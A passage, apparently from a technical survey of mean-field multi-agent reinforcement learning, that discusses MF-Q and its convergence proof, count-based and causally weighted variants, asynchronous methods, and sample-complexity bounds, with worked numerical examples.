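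That loss can be large, because a sum of pairwise terms can only change linearly with the shares. For example, if an enemy falls only when at least three of an agent's four neighbours attack it, the true values for zero to four attackers are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line gives 0.4 for two attackers and 0.7 for three, instead of 0 and 1.

A neural network with nonlinear layers does not have this limitation. For a fixed number of neighbours, the mean action determines how many neighbours take each action, so a large enough network can represent any function of those counts, including the threshold at three attackers. One of the 2018 test tasks has a reward that rises and then falls as the sum of all actions increases, and a linear function cannot fit that reward. The exact symmetry argument for counts therefore justifies the method better than the Taylor expansion does, if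 the neighbours are interchangeable and no agent outside the neighbourhood matters. Later versions keep a separate mean for each type of agent.

The extra flexibility makes learning harder. With 100 neighbours and five actions, there are about 4.6 million possible mean actions. With pairwise terms, 25 numbers per state would determine the values of all these mean actions, whereas a general function of the mean action has to be learned across the whole range.

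### The update rule

The algorithm, known as MF-Q, uses the ordinary Q-learning update with a different value for the next state:

$$Q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, \bar a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(\mathbf{s}, a_i, \bar a_i) + \alpha\,\big[r_i + \gamma\, v_i(\mathbf{s}')\big].$$

Here $v_i(\mathbf{s}')$ is the expected Q-value when all agents follow their current policies. Agents choose actions with a Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more likely:

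$$\pi_i(a \mid \mathbf{s}, \bar a_i) = \frac{e^{Q_i(\mathbf{s}, a, \bar a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{Q_i(\mathbf{s}, b, \bar a_i)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. (Some copies of the 2018 paper print a minus sign in the exponents, which would favour the worst actions.)

An agent needs the mean action in order to choose, but the mean action depends on what everyone chooses. MF-Q breaks this circle by alternation:

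1. Each agent samples an action using the previous mean action.
2. The algorithm averages the sampled actions to obtain a new mean action for each agent.
3. Each agent's policy responds to the new mean action.

In the neural-network version, the algorithm stores transitions with their mean actions and trains on random batches of them. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies $v_i$, so the target does not shift with every training step. A variant, MF-AC, trains a separate policy network and uses the mean-action Q-function as its critic.

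### Nine agents on a grid

Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3×3 grid whose opposite edges are joined, so each has four neighbours. Each agent chooses up or down, and its reward is the number of neighbours that make the same choice, minus 2. The agents have no state, so the update contains no future value. The pairwise factorisation is exact here because the reward equals the average of four pairwise values, which are 2 for each neighbour that agrees and −2 for each that disagrees.

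An agent's table has ten entries, for two actions and five possible mean actions. A table over the joint actions of all nine agents would have 512. The learning rate is 0.1. At one point the agent in the bottom left corner chooses down, as do all its neighbours, and it receives a reward of 2. Its estimate for this case rises from 0.82 to

$$0.82 + 0.1 \times (2.0 - 0.82) = 0.938.$$

| Own action | Neighbours choosing up | True reward | Before the update | After the update | At convergence |
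|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0% | 2 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Down | 25% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Up | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries follow the 2018 paper, which truncates 0.938 to 0.93. Starting from 0, five such rewards produce the estimate of 0.82, and about 50 more bring it to 2.00. The last row never changes because the agent never chooses up when all its neighbours do. The group has settled on choosing down, and the agent has not learned that up would have worked just as well.

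### The convergence proof

According to the main theorem in the 2018 paper, MF-Q converges to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions. First, rewards are bounded and agents try every action in every situation infinitely often. Second, the agents' policies gradually become greedy, which for a Boltzmann policy means that the temperature falls to zero. Third, every stage game that arises during training has an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

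A global optimum gives every agent its highest possible payoff at once. At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating alone, and no agent loses if the others deviate. The two-road congestion game has neither. Each driver does best when alone on the first road, and only one driver can be, so there is no global optimum. If everyone else takes that road, a driver who keeps to the equilibrium policy expects −0.48 instead of −0.4, so the equilibrium is not a saddle point. The theorem therefore does not cover this game, even though it is an ordinary traffic problem with a large population.

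Agents that share one reward have a global optimum, the best cell of their common payoff table, but there may be several. The proof shows that all global optima have the same value, but two agents can still each play their part in a different one, as in the game where two robots must pick different tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that Nash Q-learning can diverge when agents select different equilibria.

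The condition comes from Nash Q-learning. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a lemma in the original 1998 proof and proposed stronger assumptions to repair it. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) still relies on conditions of this kind. These conditions are not always necessary in practice. Hu and Wellman tested two grid games whose stage games violated them, and learning still converged consistently in one of the two. Yang and colleagues also found that MF-Q can converge without them.

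The proof has two further problems. It splits each update into the Nash Q-learning update and the difference between the mean-field value and the Nash value. The Nash Q-learning update shrinks the error by the factor $\gamma$, so the proof must show that the difference vanishes. To do so, it uses the alternation between policies and mean actions, which, with two actions, is a contraction if $\tau > K/2$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Q-function with respect to actions. But the theorem requires $\tau$ to fall to zero, so this condition eventually fails unless $K$ vanishes too.

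The 3×3 game shows why this matters. Suppose that the agents know the true Q-values and that a share $x$ of them chooses up. Up is then worth $4x-2$ and down $2-4x$, so the next share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8x-4)/\tau}}.$$

Here $K = 4$, and the alternation is a contraction if $\tau > 2$. It then converges to $x = 1/2$, where the agents choose at random and earn 0 on average. At $\tau = 1$, the map is no longer a contraction and has two stable solutions, in which about 98 percent of agents choose the same action and the average payoff is about 1.8. The contraction argument therefore applies only at temperatures too high for the agents to coordinate. In *Learning Mean-Field Games*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) found a related tension in mean-field games. Simply combining Q-learning with repeated best responses was unstable, so they used Boltzmann policies to stabilise the method.

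The other problem is that the proof measures errors in a Q-function of the full joint action, while MF-Q stores one value per mean action. If two joint actions have the same mean but different Nash Q-values, a single entry cannot equal both. These gaps leave experiments as the main evidence that MF-Q works, but they do not show that it fails.

### The joint state remains

Averaging the actions does not shrink the joint state $\mathbf{s}$, which still lists every agent's state. Suppose ten warehouse robots each choose among five actions. For each robot, the mean action of the other nine can take 715 values, which gives 3,575 combinations with its own action instead of 9,765,625 joint actions. But its table needs a value for each combination in each of the 1,048,576 joint states, or about 3.7 billion entries, compared with about 20 million in the exact count table. Each additional robot multiplies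 the number of joint states by four.

This problem is easy to miss because two of the three tasks in the 2018 experiments have no state. In larger environments, agents typically see only their surroundings, which keeps the input small. The convergence theorem does not cover that case because it assumes that every agent observes the full state.

### Neighbourhoods that leave out relevant agents

*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) shows how the pairwise factorisation can select the wrong joint action. In its model of a company, each employee chooses to act in their own interest, in the group's interest or with a balance of the two. Individual rewards depend on the employee's own choice, while the group reward depends on everyone's.

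The smallest example has four employees connected in a ring. If the group reward in each pairwise term depends only on the two employees involved, the best joint actions use only the selfish and group-minded options and earn 12 in total. If the group reward depends on all four employees' choices, the best joint action has one selfish employee, one balanced and two group-minded, and earns 13.

He and colleagues propose replacing the mean action with the number of agents taking each action, which loses no relevant information if only these counts matter. In their setting, agents observe each other's actions only through noisy private signals. Each agent therefore maintains beliefs about every other agent, and a dynamic program combines these beliefs into probabilities for the counts. In a 2022 follow-up, *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability*, they instead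 model beliefs about the whole population and find that predictions become more accurate as the number of agents increases.

The 2021 experiments compared counts with mean actions in two actor-critic algorithms, for 27 to 100 agents and five patterns of connections. Both algorithms reached the same policy values.

| Summary of the other agents | Value, 27 agents | Value, 100 agents | Share of optimum, 100 agents |
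|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, any pattern | 3,180 | 11,910 | 100% |
| Mean action, fully connected | 3,180 | 11,910 | 100% |
| Mean action, circle | 2,700 | 9,960 | 84% |
| Mean action, lattice | 2,820 | 9,450 | 79% |
| Mean action, star | 1,740 | 6,120 | 51% |
| Mean action, tree | 1,620 | 6,000 | 50% |

Learners that used mean actions needed 43 percent fewer episodes on average, but they found the optimum only when everyone was connected to everyone else. The connections determine only whose actions enter the mean. The rewards always depend on the whole company, and the count-based learners always counted all agents. The losses therefore mainly reflect missing information about distant agents. When the mean covered everyone, it held the same information as the counts, and the learners that used it performed just as well, even though the reward is not a sum over pairs. A comparison with counts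 restricted to the same neighbours would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of missing information.

### Giving neighbours different weights

A plain average also treats a neighbour that is attacking the same as one that is wandering past. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, weight each neighbour by how much it could change the agent's policy. Their algorithm, CMFQ, computes the policy twice, once with the mean action as input and once with neighbour $k$'s action in its place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_k$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and the weight is

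$$w_k = \frac{D_k + \varepsilon}{\sum_l (D_l + \varepsilon)}.$$

Ma and colleagues call this a causal effect because the algorithm intervenes on the input instead of measuring a correlation. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the weights nearly equal, so the method approximates MF-Q. Suppose nine of ten neighbours are moving and each have a divergence of 0.01, while the tenth is attacking and has a divergence of 0.5. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the attacker's weight is about 0.85, compared with 0.1 in MF-Q.

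However, the formula does not identify which neighbours matter. $D_k$ depends on neighbour $k$ only through its action, so two neighbours taking the same action get the same weight, wherever they are. For a given state and policy, the weighted mean is therefore a function of the ordinary mean and adds no information. It may still help by making rare but important actions stand out more in the network's input.

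In a battle game with 64 agents on each side, CMFQ beat an attention-based weighting, which beat MF-Q. Random weights did worse than equal ones, so the improvement did not come from unequal weights alone. Ma and colleagues then tested the agents trained at this size in larger battles against MF-Q agents trained at the larger size. CMFQ won nearly all battles with 100 agents per side, but only 32 percent with 400. In a second game, they trained 20 predators to surround 40 prey and tested up to 180 predators with 360 prey. CMFQ's predators received more reward than those of MF-Q and the attention-based method, and their reward changed less with population size.

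### When some agents are idle

The mean action is defined only when agents act, but a taxi carrying a passenger or a job waiting in a queue may have no decision to make. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* argues that reusing an idle agent's last action creates a bias that does not disappear in a large population. The paper replaces the mean action with the distribution $\mu$ of agents across states, which is still defined when agents are idle because every agent has a state. This also removes the joint state from the policy's input.

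If $B$ of the $N$ agents act at each step, the expected next distribution is

$$\mu'(s') = \sum_s \mu(s)\Big[\frac{B}{N}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,\mu)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu) + \Big(1-\frac{B}{N}\Big)P_0(s' \mid s,\mu)\Big],$$

where $P_0$ describes how idle agents move. The learning algorithm, TMF-PG, alternates between running the current policy to observe the path of $\mu$ and improving the policy against that path.

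The paper proves that exploitability is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$ for any $B$ that satisfies a contraction condition. It also proves that the equilibrium is unique and that TMF-PG converges to it, provided each round's policy gets closer to a best response. These results require crowding to lower values by more than $L_V$ plus a further term. This is very demanding, because $L_V$ is an upper bound on how strongly a fixed policy's value depends on the population's path.

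In the first experiment, 100 agents choose among five resources. An agent's reward is the value of its resource, between 0.5 and 1.5, minus the square of the share of agents using it. TMF-PG achieved an average reward between 1.109 and 1.158, regardless of how many agents chose at once, from one to all 100. Agents that looked only at current congestion earned 1.107 when they chose one by one, but when they chose all at once, they all picked the same resource and earned 0.5.

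With a large population, the equilibrium of this game can be calculated by hand. The best resource attracts 62.5 percent of agents and the second-best 37.5 percent, and each agent earns 1.109. A planner could raise this to about 1.17. TMF-PG scores above the equilibrium payoff, which is good for the group but does not show that it found the equilibrium it is supposed to find. Measuring exploitability would have tested this directly. The experiment also omits MF-Q on the grounds that it requires simultaneous actions, although MF-Q could have run in the case where all 100 agents choose at once.

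A second experiment has agents repeatedly join one of five queues, where the server with the highest reward slows sharply once too many agents are waiting. Which agents can act depends on who has finished, so $B$ varies on its own. With 50 agents, TMF-PG earned 8.29 per agent, against 6.38 for the short-sighted rule. With 150 agents, the advantage shrank from 30 percent to 10 percent, as server capacities grew in proportion to the population and the short-sighted agents rarely overloaded the best server.

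## Learning guarantees: how many samples are needed

The convergence theorem for MF-Q requires agents to try every action in every situation infinitely often, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how long training will take. Sample-complexity theorems typically guarantee that after a finite number of observations $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's average reward is within $\epsilon$ of optimal (for control) or its exploitability is at most $\epsilon$ (for games). The number $n$ depends on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the problem.

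*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium in general games scales with $|A|^N$. The mean-field theorems have no such factor, but they assume different things about what the learner can observe. One "observation" ranges from a single robot's move to the exact response of an infinite population.

### What counts as an observation

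The strongest assumption is access to a simulator of the mean-field limit, which lets the learner choose a population distribution and observe transitions under it. Huang, Yardim and He (2024), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that much work on mean-field games assumes this even for distributions that no policy could produce. Under their weaker assumption, every run starts from the same known distribution. A central controller gives one policy to a very large population and possibly a different one to a single agent, and the learner sees that agent's trajectory.

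For a finite number of agents, a generative model is a simulator that the learner can set to any joint state and joint action. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses one to estimate how each agent's payoff changes with its policy, by simulating runs from every state with every possible first action. In a class of potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from deviating, reaching error $\epsilon$ this way takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

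Online learning is harder because the learner has only the $N$-agent system and must wait for it to reach an informative state. In an example from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, a player needs just one observation from a particular state to find the right strategy, but equilibrium play never visits that state. If the state turns up in one run out of 1,000 during learning, the player waits 1,000 runs on average for an observation that a generative model would provide in one query.

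Carmona and Laurière study policy-gradient learning separately for a simulator of the mean-field limit and a simulator of a finite population. A finite population gives noisy estimates of the limit, so a guarantee for one simulator does not automatically apply to the other.

### Covering the distributions with a grid

In the limiting control problem, the Q-function depends on the distribution $\mu$ and the planner's rule $h$, and satisfies

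$$Q(\mu,h) = \bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma \max_{h'} Q(\Phi(\mu,h), h').$$

Both inputs are continuous, so no table can hold $Q$ exactly. Gu and colleagues, in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, approximate it as follows:

1. Choose a grid of pairs $(\mu,h)$ such that every possible pair is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a grid point.
2. Run the system with a policy that sometimes picks a rule from the grid at random. For each grid point, average the rewards and next distributions observed within a distance $\epsilon$.
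3. Stop collecting data once every grid point has at least one nearby observation.
4. Repeat the Bellman update on the grid. The next distribution usually falls between grid points, so estimate its value by a weighted average of the grid points within $\epsilon$. This averaging is called kernel regression.

One observation per grid point is enough because the limiting dynamics are deterministic. An earlier algorithm added common noise so that standard theory for random systems would apply. According to Gu and colleagues, the number of samples that algorithm needs grows faster than the fourth power of the time needed to visit the whole grid. If that time is 1,331 steps, the fourth power is about 3 trillion.

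The error of the grid method shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$. Let $L_{\bar r}$ and $L_\Phi = 1+2L_P$ be the Lipschitz constants of the average reward and the population update. If $\gamma L_\Phi < 1$, the best Q-function using only grid rules has a finite Lipschitz constant $L_Q = L_{\bar r}/(1-\gamma L_\Phi)$. Let $e$ be the largest error at a grid point once the updates have converged. Between grid points, the error is at most $e + L_Q\epsilon$. An observation taken up to $\epsilon$ away from its grid point also shifts the reward by at most $L_{\bar r}\epsilon$ and the next distribution by at most $L_\Phi\epsilon$. Hence

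$$e \le L_{\bar r}\,\epsilon + \gamma\big(e + L_Q\,\epsilon + L_Q L_\Phi\,\epsilon\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \le \frac{L_{\bar r} + \gamma L_Q(1+L_\Phi)}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon.$$

Restricting the planner to rules on the grid costs another term of order $\epsilon$. (The bound printed in the paper also contains the Lipschitz constant of the kernel weights. These weights must drop to zero within a distance $\epsilon$, so their Lipschitz constant grows at least like $1/\epsilon$, and the printed bound does not shrink as the grid gets finer. The comparison above avoids this.)

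The condition $\gamma L_\Phi < 1$ is another cap on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it requires $L_P$ to be below about 0.056.

The number of agents appears nowhere in this calculation, so the same grid serves a thousand robots or a million. But a distribution over $|S|$ states has $|S|-1$ free shares, and a rule has $|A|-1$ free probabilities in each state. Together they have

$$(|S|-1) + |S|(|A|-1) = d-1$$

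dimensions, so the number of grid points grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$. The next table gives exact counts when all shares and probabilities are multiples of 10 or 5 percent.

| States | Actions | $d$ | Grid points, 10% steps | Grid points, 5% steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1,331 | 9,261 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | about 19 million | about 2.8 billion |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

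The last row is the warehouse fleet. Even with 10 percent steps, its grid has 28 times as many points as the joint Q-table for ten robots. Many of these points are redundant because their rules differ only in states that no robot occupies. A grid over the shares of robots at each state-action pair would have about 20 million points. But it would still have 19 dimensions, so its size would also grow rapidly as the steps became finer.

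Visiting every grid point takes longer still. Gu and colleagues assume that a planner can steer the population from any distribution to the neighbourhood of any other within $m$ steps, using only rules on the grid. If there are $n_h$ such rules, $n_g$ grid points in total, and the planner explores at random with probability $q$, the expected time to visit them all is at most

$$(m+1)\left(\frac{n_h}{q}\right)^{m+1} \log n_g.$$

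With two states, two actions and 10 percent increments, $n_h = 121$. For $m = 3$ and $q = 1$, the bound is about 6 billion steps for a grid of 1,331 points. The bound is this large because the proof relies on random exploration to hit on one particular sequence of $m+1$ rules. A planner that chose rules deliberately would need fewer steps but would still have to cover the grid.

### Learning along the population's path

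For mean-field games, Huang, He and Krause prove a much better result. Learning an equilibrium takes about as many samples as solving a logarithmic number of single-agent problems. The learner knows the rewards and starting distribution of a game with $H$ steps, and has a list $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models of the dynamics. The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list (realisability) and that all candidates have finite Lipschitz constants. It does not assume contraction or monotone rewards.

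From a known start, a fixed policy takes the population through just $H$ distributions. In the warehouse with $H = 10$, someone who knew that path would only have to estimate $Hd = 200$ sets of next-state probabilities. A Q-function over all possible distributions contains far more information. An equilibrium does not require that extra information, because no single agent can change the population's path.

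Huang, He and Krause turn this into a lemma about wrong models. Suppose the population follows $\pi$, and a candidate model correctly predicts a single agent's transitions at every population distribution that arises, whatever that agent does. The model then gives the right population path, rewards and gain from every deviation. If $\pi$ is an equilibrium in the model, it is therefore an equilibrium in reality, even if the model is badly wrong about every other distribution.

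#### Counting surprises

Model-based eluder dimensions measure how many observations it takes to discard the wrong models. Such a dimension is the length of the longest sequence of observation points in which, at every point, some pair of candidate models differs by more than $\epsilon$ after agreeing closely at all earlier points.

Huang, Yardim and He define the eluder dimension over triples $(s,a,\mu)$ and call it the mean-field model-based eluder dimension, or MF-MBED. Their algorithm keeps the models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. For control, it runs the policy with the highest reward that any of the remaining models predicts. For games, it picks a remaining model at random, computes an equilibrium, and then finds the deviation from it with the largest gain under any of the remaining models. It collects data from both the equilibrium policy and the deviation.

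The bound on the number of trajectories is proportional to $\text{MF-MBED}/\epsilon^2$ times $\big(((1+L_P)^H-1)/L_P\big)^2$, a factor of about a million for $L_P = 1$ and $H = 10$. If every policy's population update is a contraction with factor $c < 1$, the bound contains $(1+L_P/(1-c))^2$ instead, which does not grow with $H$.

Huang, He and Krause show that MF-MBED can be exponential in $|S|$ even when the state and action sets are finite. They replace it with the partial dimension P-MBED, which uses only pairs $(s,a)$. Each model makes its predictions for the population path that it computes itself under a given policy. P-MBED is at most $d$, the number of such pairs, because the two models must agree closely on any pair already in the sequence, so no pair can appear twice.

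#### Halving the list of models

In each round, the algorithm either eliminates at least half of the remaining candidate models or stops with an approximate equilibrium. Two models are neighbours under a given policy if they make nearly the same predictions along their own population paths.

In some rounds there is a policy for which no model has more than half of the list as neighbours. The algorithm runs that policy and discards the models that do not fit the resulting data. The remaining models are neighbours of the true model, so they make up at most half of the list.

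Otherwise, every policy has a central model with more than half of the list as neighbours. The algorithm then constructs and runs a "bridge policy", which is an approximate equilibrium of its own central model. If a surviving model shows that the policy is close to an equilibrium, the algorithm returns the policy. If not, the central model must predict the policy's path incorrectly, so the algorithm discards that model and all its neighbours.

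A list of a million models takes at most 20 rounds. Within each round the population's policy is fixed, so the learner faces a single-agent problem. The total number of trajectories is of order

$$\frac{H^7(1+L_R H)^2}{\epsilon^2}\;\text{P-MBED}\;\log^3\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\delta},$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where $L_R$ is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards. For the warehouse, $H^7 d/\epsilon^2$ alone is 20 billion when $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with total reward scaled to at most 1. The theorem is therefore informative mainly about how the requirement grows, and it grows only linearly with $d$ if the list of models stays the same.

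That last condition matters because a learner who knows only that the crowd's effect on transitions is Lipschitz continuous needs a list that allows for separate behaviour in every region of the space of distributions. Huang, He and Krause note that $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ can then be exponential in $d$. With 25 states and shares measured in steps of 10 percent, there are about 131 million distributions, so $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ could be of at least that order, and the bound contains its cube. The logarithm is small when the crowd acts through something simple, such as its average position, or through a network with a modest number of weights. The guarantee therefore removes the exponential growth in the number of samples only for learners who already know roughly what form the crowd's influence takes.

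### Why a planner may have to search everywhere

Knowing where agents start does not make cooperative control equally easy. Huang, He and Krause prove this with a system in which everyone begins in one state and each action leads to a different state, so the planner can produce any distribution over those states at the second step. Agents then reach a state with reward 1 with probability $1/2$, or up to $1/2 + 2\epsilon$ if the population is close to one hidden distribution $\mu^*$.

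Querying a distribution far from $\mu^*$ gives a planner no information about where $\mu^*$ is. When $L_P = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the construction has 1,771 possible locations for $\mu^*$ with 4 states, 10 million with 10 states and 69 billion with 20 states. Each query can test at most one location, even if it returns the exact transition probabilities along the policy's path. A planner that makes fewer queries than about half the number of locations fails at least half the time in some version of the system. The number of queries needed grows like $(L_P/(|S|\epsilon))^{|S|-1}$.

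If the same system is treated as a game, learning an equilibrium takes no samples, because every policy is one. An agent's own state and action at the second step do not affect its chance of a reward, and a single agent is too small to affect the crowd. Equilibria are easier to learn here partly because they do not have to earn the hidden bonus, and almost all of them miss it.

The lower bound matters more for precision than for avoiding large losses. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a planner who misses $\mu^*$ loses at most 0.02 out of 0.52, because Lipschitz continuity limits how high such a narrow peak can be. A planner willing to accept half a percentage point less than the best of a few sensible plans may not care, though the theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that always finds a nearly optimal policy.

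### Few samples, too much computation

The halving algorithm saves samples by doing an enormous amount of calculation between experiments. To find a bridge policy, it compares models under a grid of policies. If action probabilities are multiples of 10 percent, the warehouse has 1,001 possible action distributions per state. With four states and ten steps, there are $1001^{40}$, or about $10^{120}$, policies. The proof requires an even finer grid, whose spacing shrinks exponentially with $H$.

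Huang, He and Krause also give a heuristic version that considers only the equilibria of the candidate models. It computes one equilibrium per model and compares the models with each other. It takes time polynomial in $|\mathcal{M}|$, not in its logarithm, so it is practical for a list of 100 models but infeasible for a list of every possible setting of a neural network's weights. It also requires finding equilibria of known games, a problem that is PPAD-complete in general. Huang, Yardim and He likewise assume oracles for the maximisation and equilibrium steps and count only samples.

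### When a policy must respond to the distribution

All of this assumes that the population follows a predictable path, which it doesn't under common noise. In the computer network with quiet days and attack days, the population's distribution on the tenth day depends on which of the previous nine were attack days, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possibilities. A complete plan has to cover 1,023 distributions over ten days, instead of ten, and about a billion over 30 days.

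A policy that depends on the current distribution need not list these histories, since different histories often lead to similar distributions. But it must then cover the whole space of distributions, which again requires a grid. Carmona and Laurière's tabular method for their general model with common noise discretises this space. A coarser summary, such as the infected share alone, may be enough if the rewards and dynamics depend on the distribution only through that summary.

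An unknown starting distribution causes the same difficulty, even without noise. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. But a mean-field equilibrium computed for a network with 1 percent of computers infected may not be an equilibrium when 30 percent are infected, because the computers' best responses depend on how the infection will spread. If there are only two or three plausible starting distributions, a designer can solve for each separately and check which one applies, but this isn't feasible if the network could start from any distribution.

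Feedback can be necessary even when the starting point is known and there is no common noise, as in the six-state game, where a finite population drifts away from the limiting path.

### Learning online from N agents

*MF-OML* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) learns from the $N$-agent system itself and also keeps the computation polynomial by assuming monotone rewards and transitions that do not depend on the population. The learner works with occupation measures, which are the shares $x_t(s,a)$ of the population in state $s$ taking action $a$ at time $t$. The warehouse with ten steps has 200 such shares.

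Occupation measures turn control problems into linear ones. As Guo and Laurière explain for a single agent, the expected reward is the sum of $x_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)$ over all times, states and actions, and the only constraints are that the shares are non-negative, match the starting distribution and satisfy

$$\sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,P_t(s' \mid s,a).$$

Dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by the total share in state $s$ gives back the policy. In a mean-field game the rewards depend on $x$ as well, and an equilibrium is an $x$ that is optimal for the rewards it produces. Hu and Zhang look for it by repeating

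$$x^{k+1} = \text{Proj}\Big[x^k + \alpha\big(r(x^k) - \eta\,x^k\big)\Big].$$

Each round shifts shares towards pairs with high rewards, then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. This projection is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The optional term $\eta\,x^k$ penalises crowding.

In the two-road game, with $\eta = 0$, the update for the share $p$ on the first road is $p \leftarrow p + \alpha(0.6 - p)$. If everyone starts on that road and $\alpha = 0.5$, the share falls from 100 percent to 80, 70 and then 65 percent, and converges to the equilibrium of 60 percent. With plain best responses to the previous day's traffic, the share swung back and forth forever.

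The two-road game is strongly monotone, meaning that rewards fall where the crowd grows, by at least a fixed multiple of the squared change in the shares. With a known model, such games need on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ rounds and no penalty. If the rewards are only monotone, the penalty is necessary, and the number of rounds rises to order $\epsilon^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon)$.

When the model is unknown, the learner has to estimate rewards and transitions. In each episode, MF-OML picks one agent at random to choose all its actions uniformly, while the other $N-1$ agents follow the current policy. This explores every reachable state with little loss in performance, since only one of the $N$ agents acts at random. Rewards depend on the population, so the algorithm estimates them afresh for each policy, but it can reuse all past data to estimate transitions. Round $k$ lasts $k^3$ episodes,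 so the first ten rounds, with one policy each, take 3,025 episodes.

Hu and Zhang measure how much the $N$ agents could gain on average by deviating and add this up over all $K$ episodes. Divided by $K$, this total is of order $K^{-1/4} + N^{-1/2}$ for strongly monotone rewards and $K^{-1/12} + N^{-1/6}$ for merely monotone ones, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many episodes under strong monotonicity and 4,096 times as many under monotonicity alone. Halving the second takes 4 and 64 times as many agents, respectively, and more episodes do not reduce it.

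The bounds are polynomial in $d$, which improves on the grid, but they are still far from practical. For strongly monotone rewards, the full second term is of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt N$, which in the warehouse is $40{,}000/\sqrt N$, ignoring constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can gain more than 10, and the bound falls below that only for more than 16 million robots. The rates also omit the smallest probability with which random actions reach any reachable state-action pair. If a robot can get to some zone at the tenth step only by choosing the right one of five actions nine times in a row, then a robot acting at random tries a given action there in about one of every 10 million episodes.

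### Rates and assumptions compared

The following table leaves out logarithmic factors in $\epsilon$ and most other constants. Here $m$ and $q$ are the steering time and exploration probability from the grid method.

| Result | Problem | What the learner observes | Main assumptions | Samples for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Control | Exact next distribution in the limit | Steerable population, $\gamma(1+2L_P)<1$ | At most order $(n_h/q)^{m+1}$ steps, with $n_h \approx \epsilon^{-\lvert S\rvert(\lvert A\rvert-1)}$ |
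| Huang, Yardim and He | Control and games | One agent's trajectories in the limit, known start | Realisable, Lipschitz | $\text{MF-MBED}/\epsilon^2$, times a factor exponential in $H$ unless updates contract |
| Huang, He and Krause | Games | The same | Realisable, Lipschitz | $\text{P-MBED}\cdot\log^3\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Huang, He and Krause | Control, lower bound | Exact transitions along the path, known start | Realisable, Lipschitz | At least order $(L_P/(\lvert S\rvert\epsilon))^{\lvert S\rvert-1}$ queries |
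| Hu and Zhang | Games | $N$ agents online | Strongly monotone rewards, transitions independent of the crowd | $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes, and $N$ of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Hu and Zhang | Games | $N$ agents online | Monotone rewards, transitions independent of the crowd | $\epsilon^{-12}$ episodes, and $N$ of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* | Potential games, no mean field | Any joint state and action | Potential structure | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |

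The exponents of $\epsilon$ are not directly comparable because the bounds make different assumptions and measure different quantities. Of the two learners with a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$, one can set its simulator to any joint state, while the other has to run the real population. Hu and Zhang bound the average over training, including the early episodes, whereas the other upper bounds concern the final policy or Q-function. The first three rows give only the number of samples needed to solve the limiting problem. A finite population of $N$ agents that uses the resulting policy also incurs the error of the mean-field approximation.

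## Smaller summaries: sampling agents and learning statistics

An exact count table and a grid over the infinite population both record the share of agents at every state-action pair, so both grow exponentially with $d$. A smaller summary can count only a random sample of the agents, or keep only the few averages that affect rewards and movements, such as the traffic on each road.

### Planning for k agents instead of N

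Anand and colleagues take the sampling route with an algorithm called SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. Their model has $N$ interchangeable local agents, such as warehouse robots, and one global agent, such as a dispatcher, with its own state $s_g$ and action $a_g$. The next states follow

$$s_g' \sim P_g(\cdot \mid s_g, a_g), \qquad s_i' \sim P_l(\cdot \mid s_i, s_g, a_i),$$

and the team's reward is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on $s_g$ and $a_g$. The other is an average over the local agents, to which each contributes an amount that depends on its own state and action and on $s_g$.

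A local agent's dynamics and reward do not depend on any other local agent's state or action. One robot can affect another only through the dispatcher, which may respond to it. The model therefore excludes traffic jams, contagion and every other direct effect of crowding. It also excludes a price that rises automatically with demand, because $P_g$ does not depend on the local agents. Without the global agent, the problem would split into $N$ separate single-agent problems.

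To learn, the algorithm ignores all but $k$ local agents, averages the local rewards over those $k$, and repeats the Bellman update on the smaller team's Q-table. A simulator supplies $m$ random next states for each update. The result is a policy for one global agent and $k$ local ones, which the full population uses as follows:

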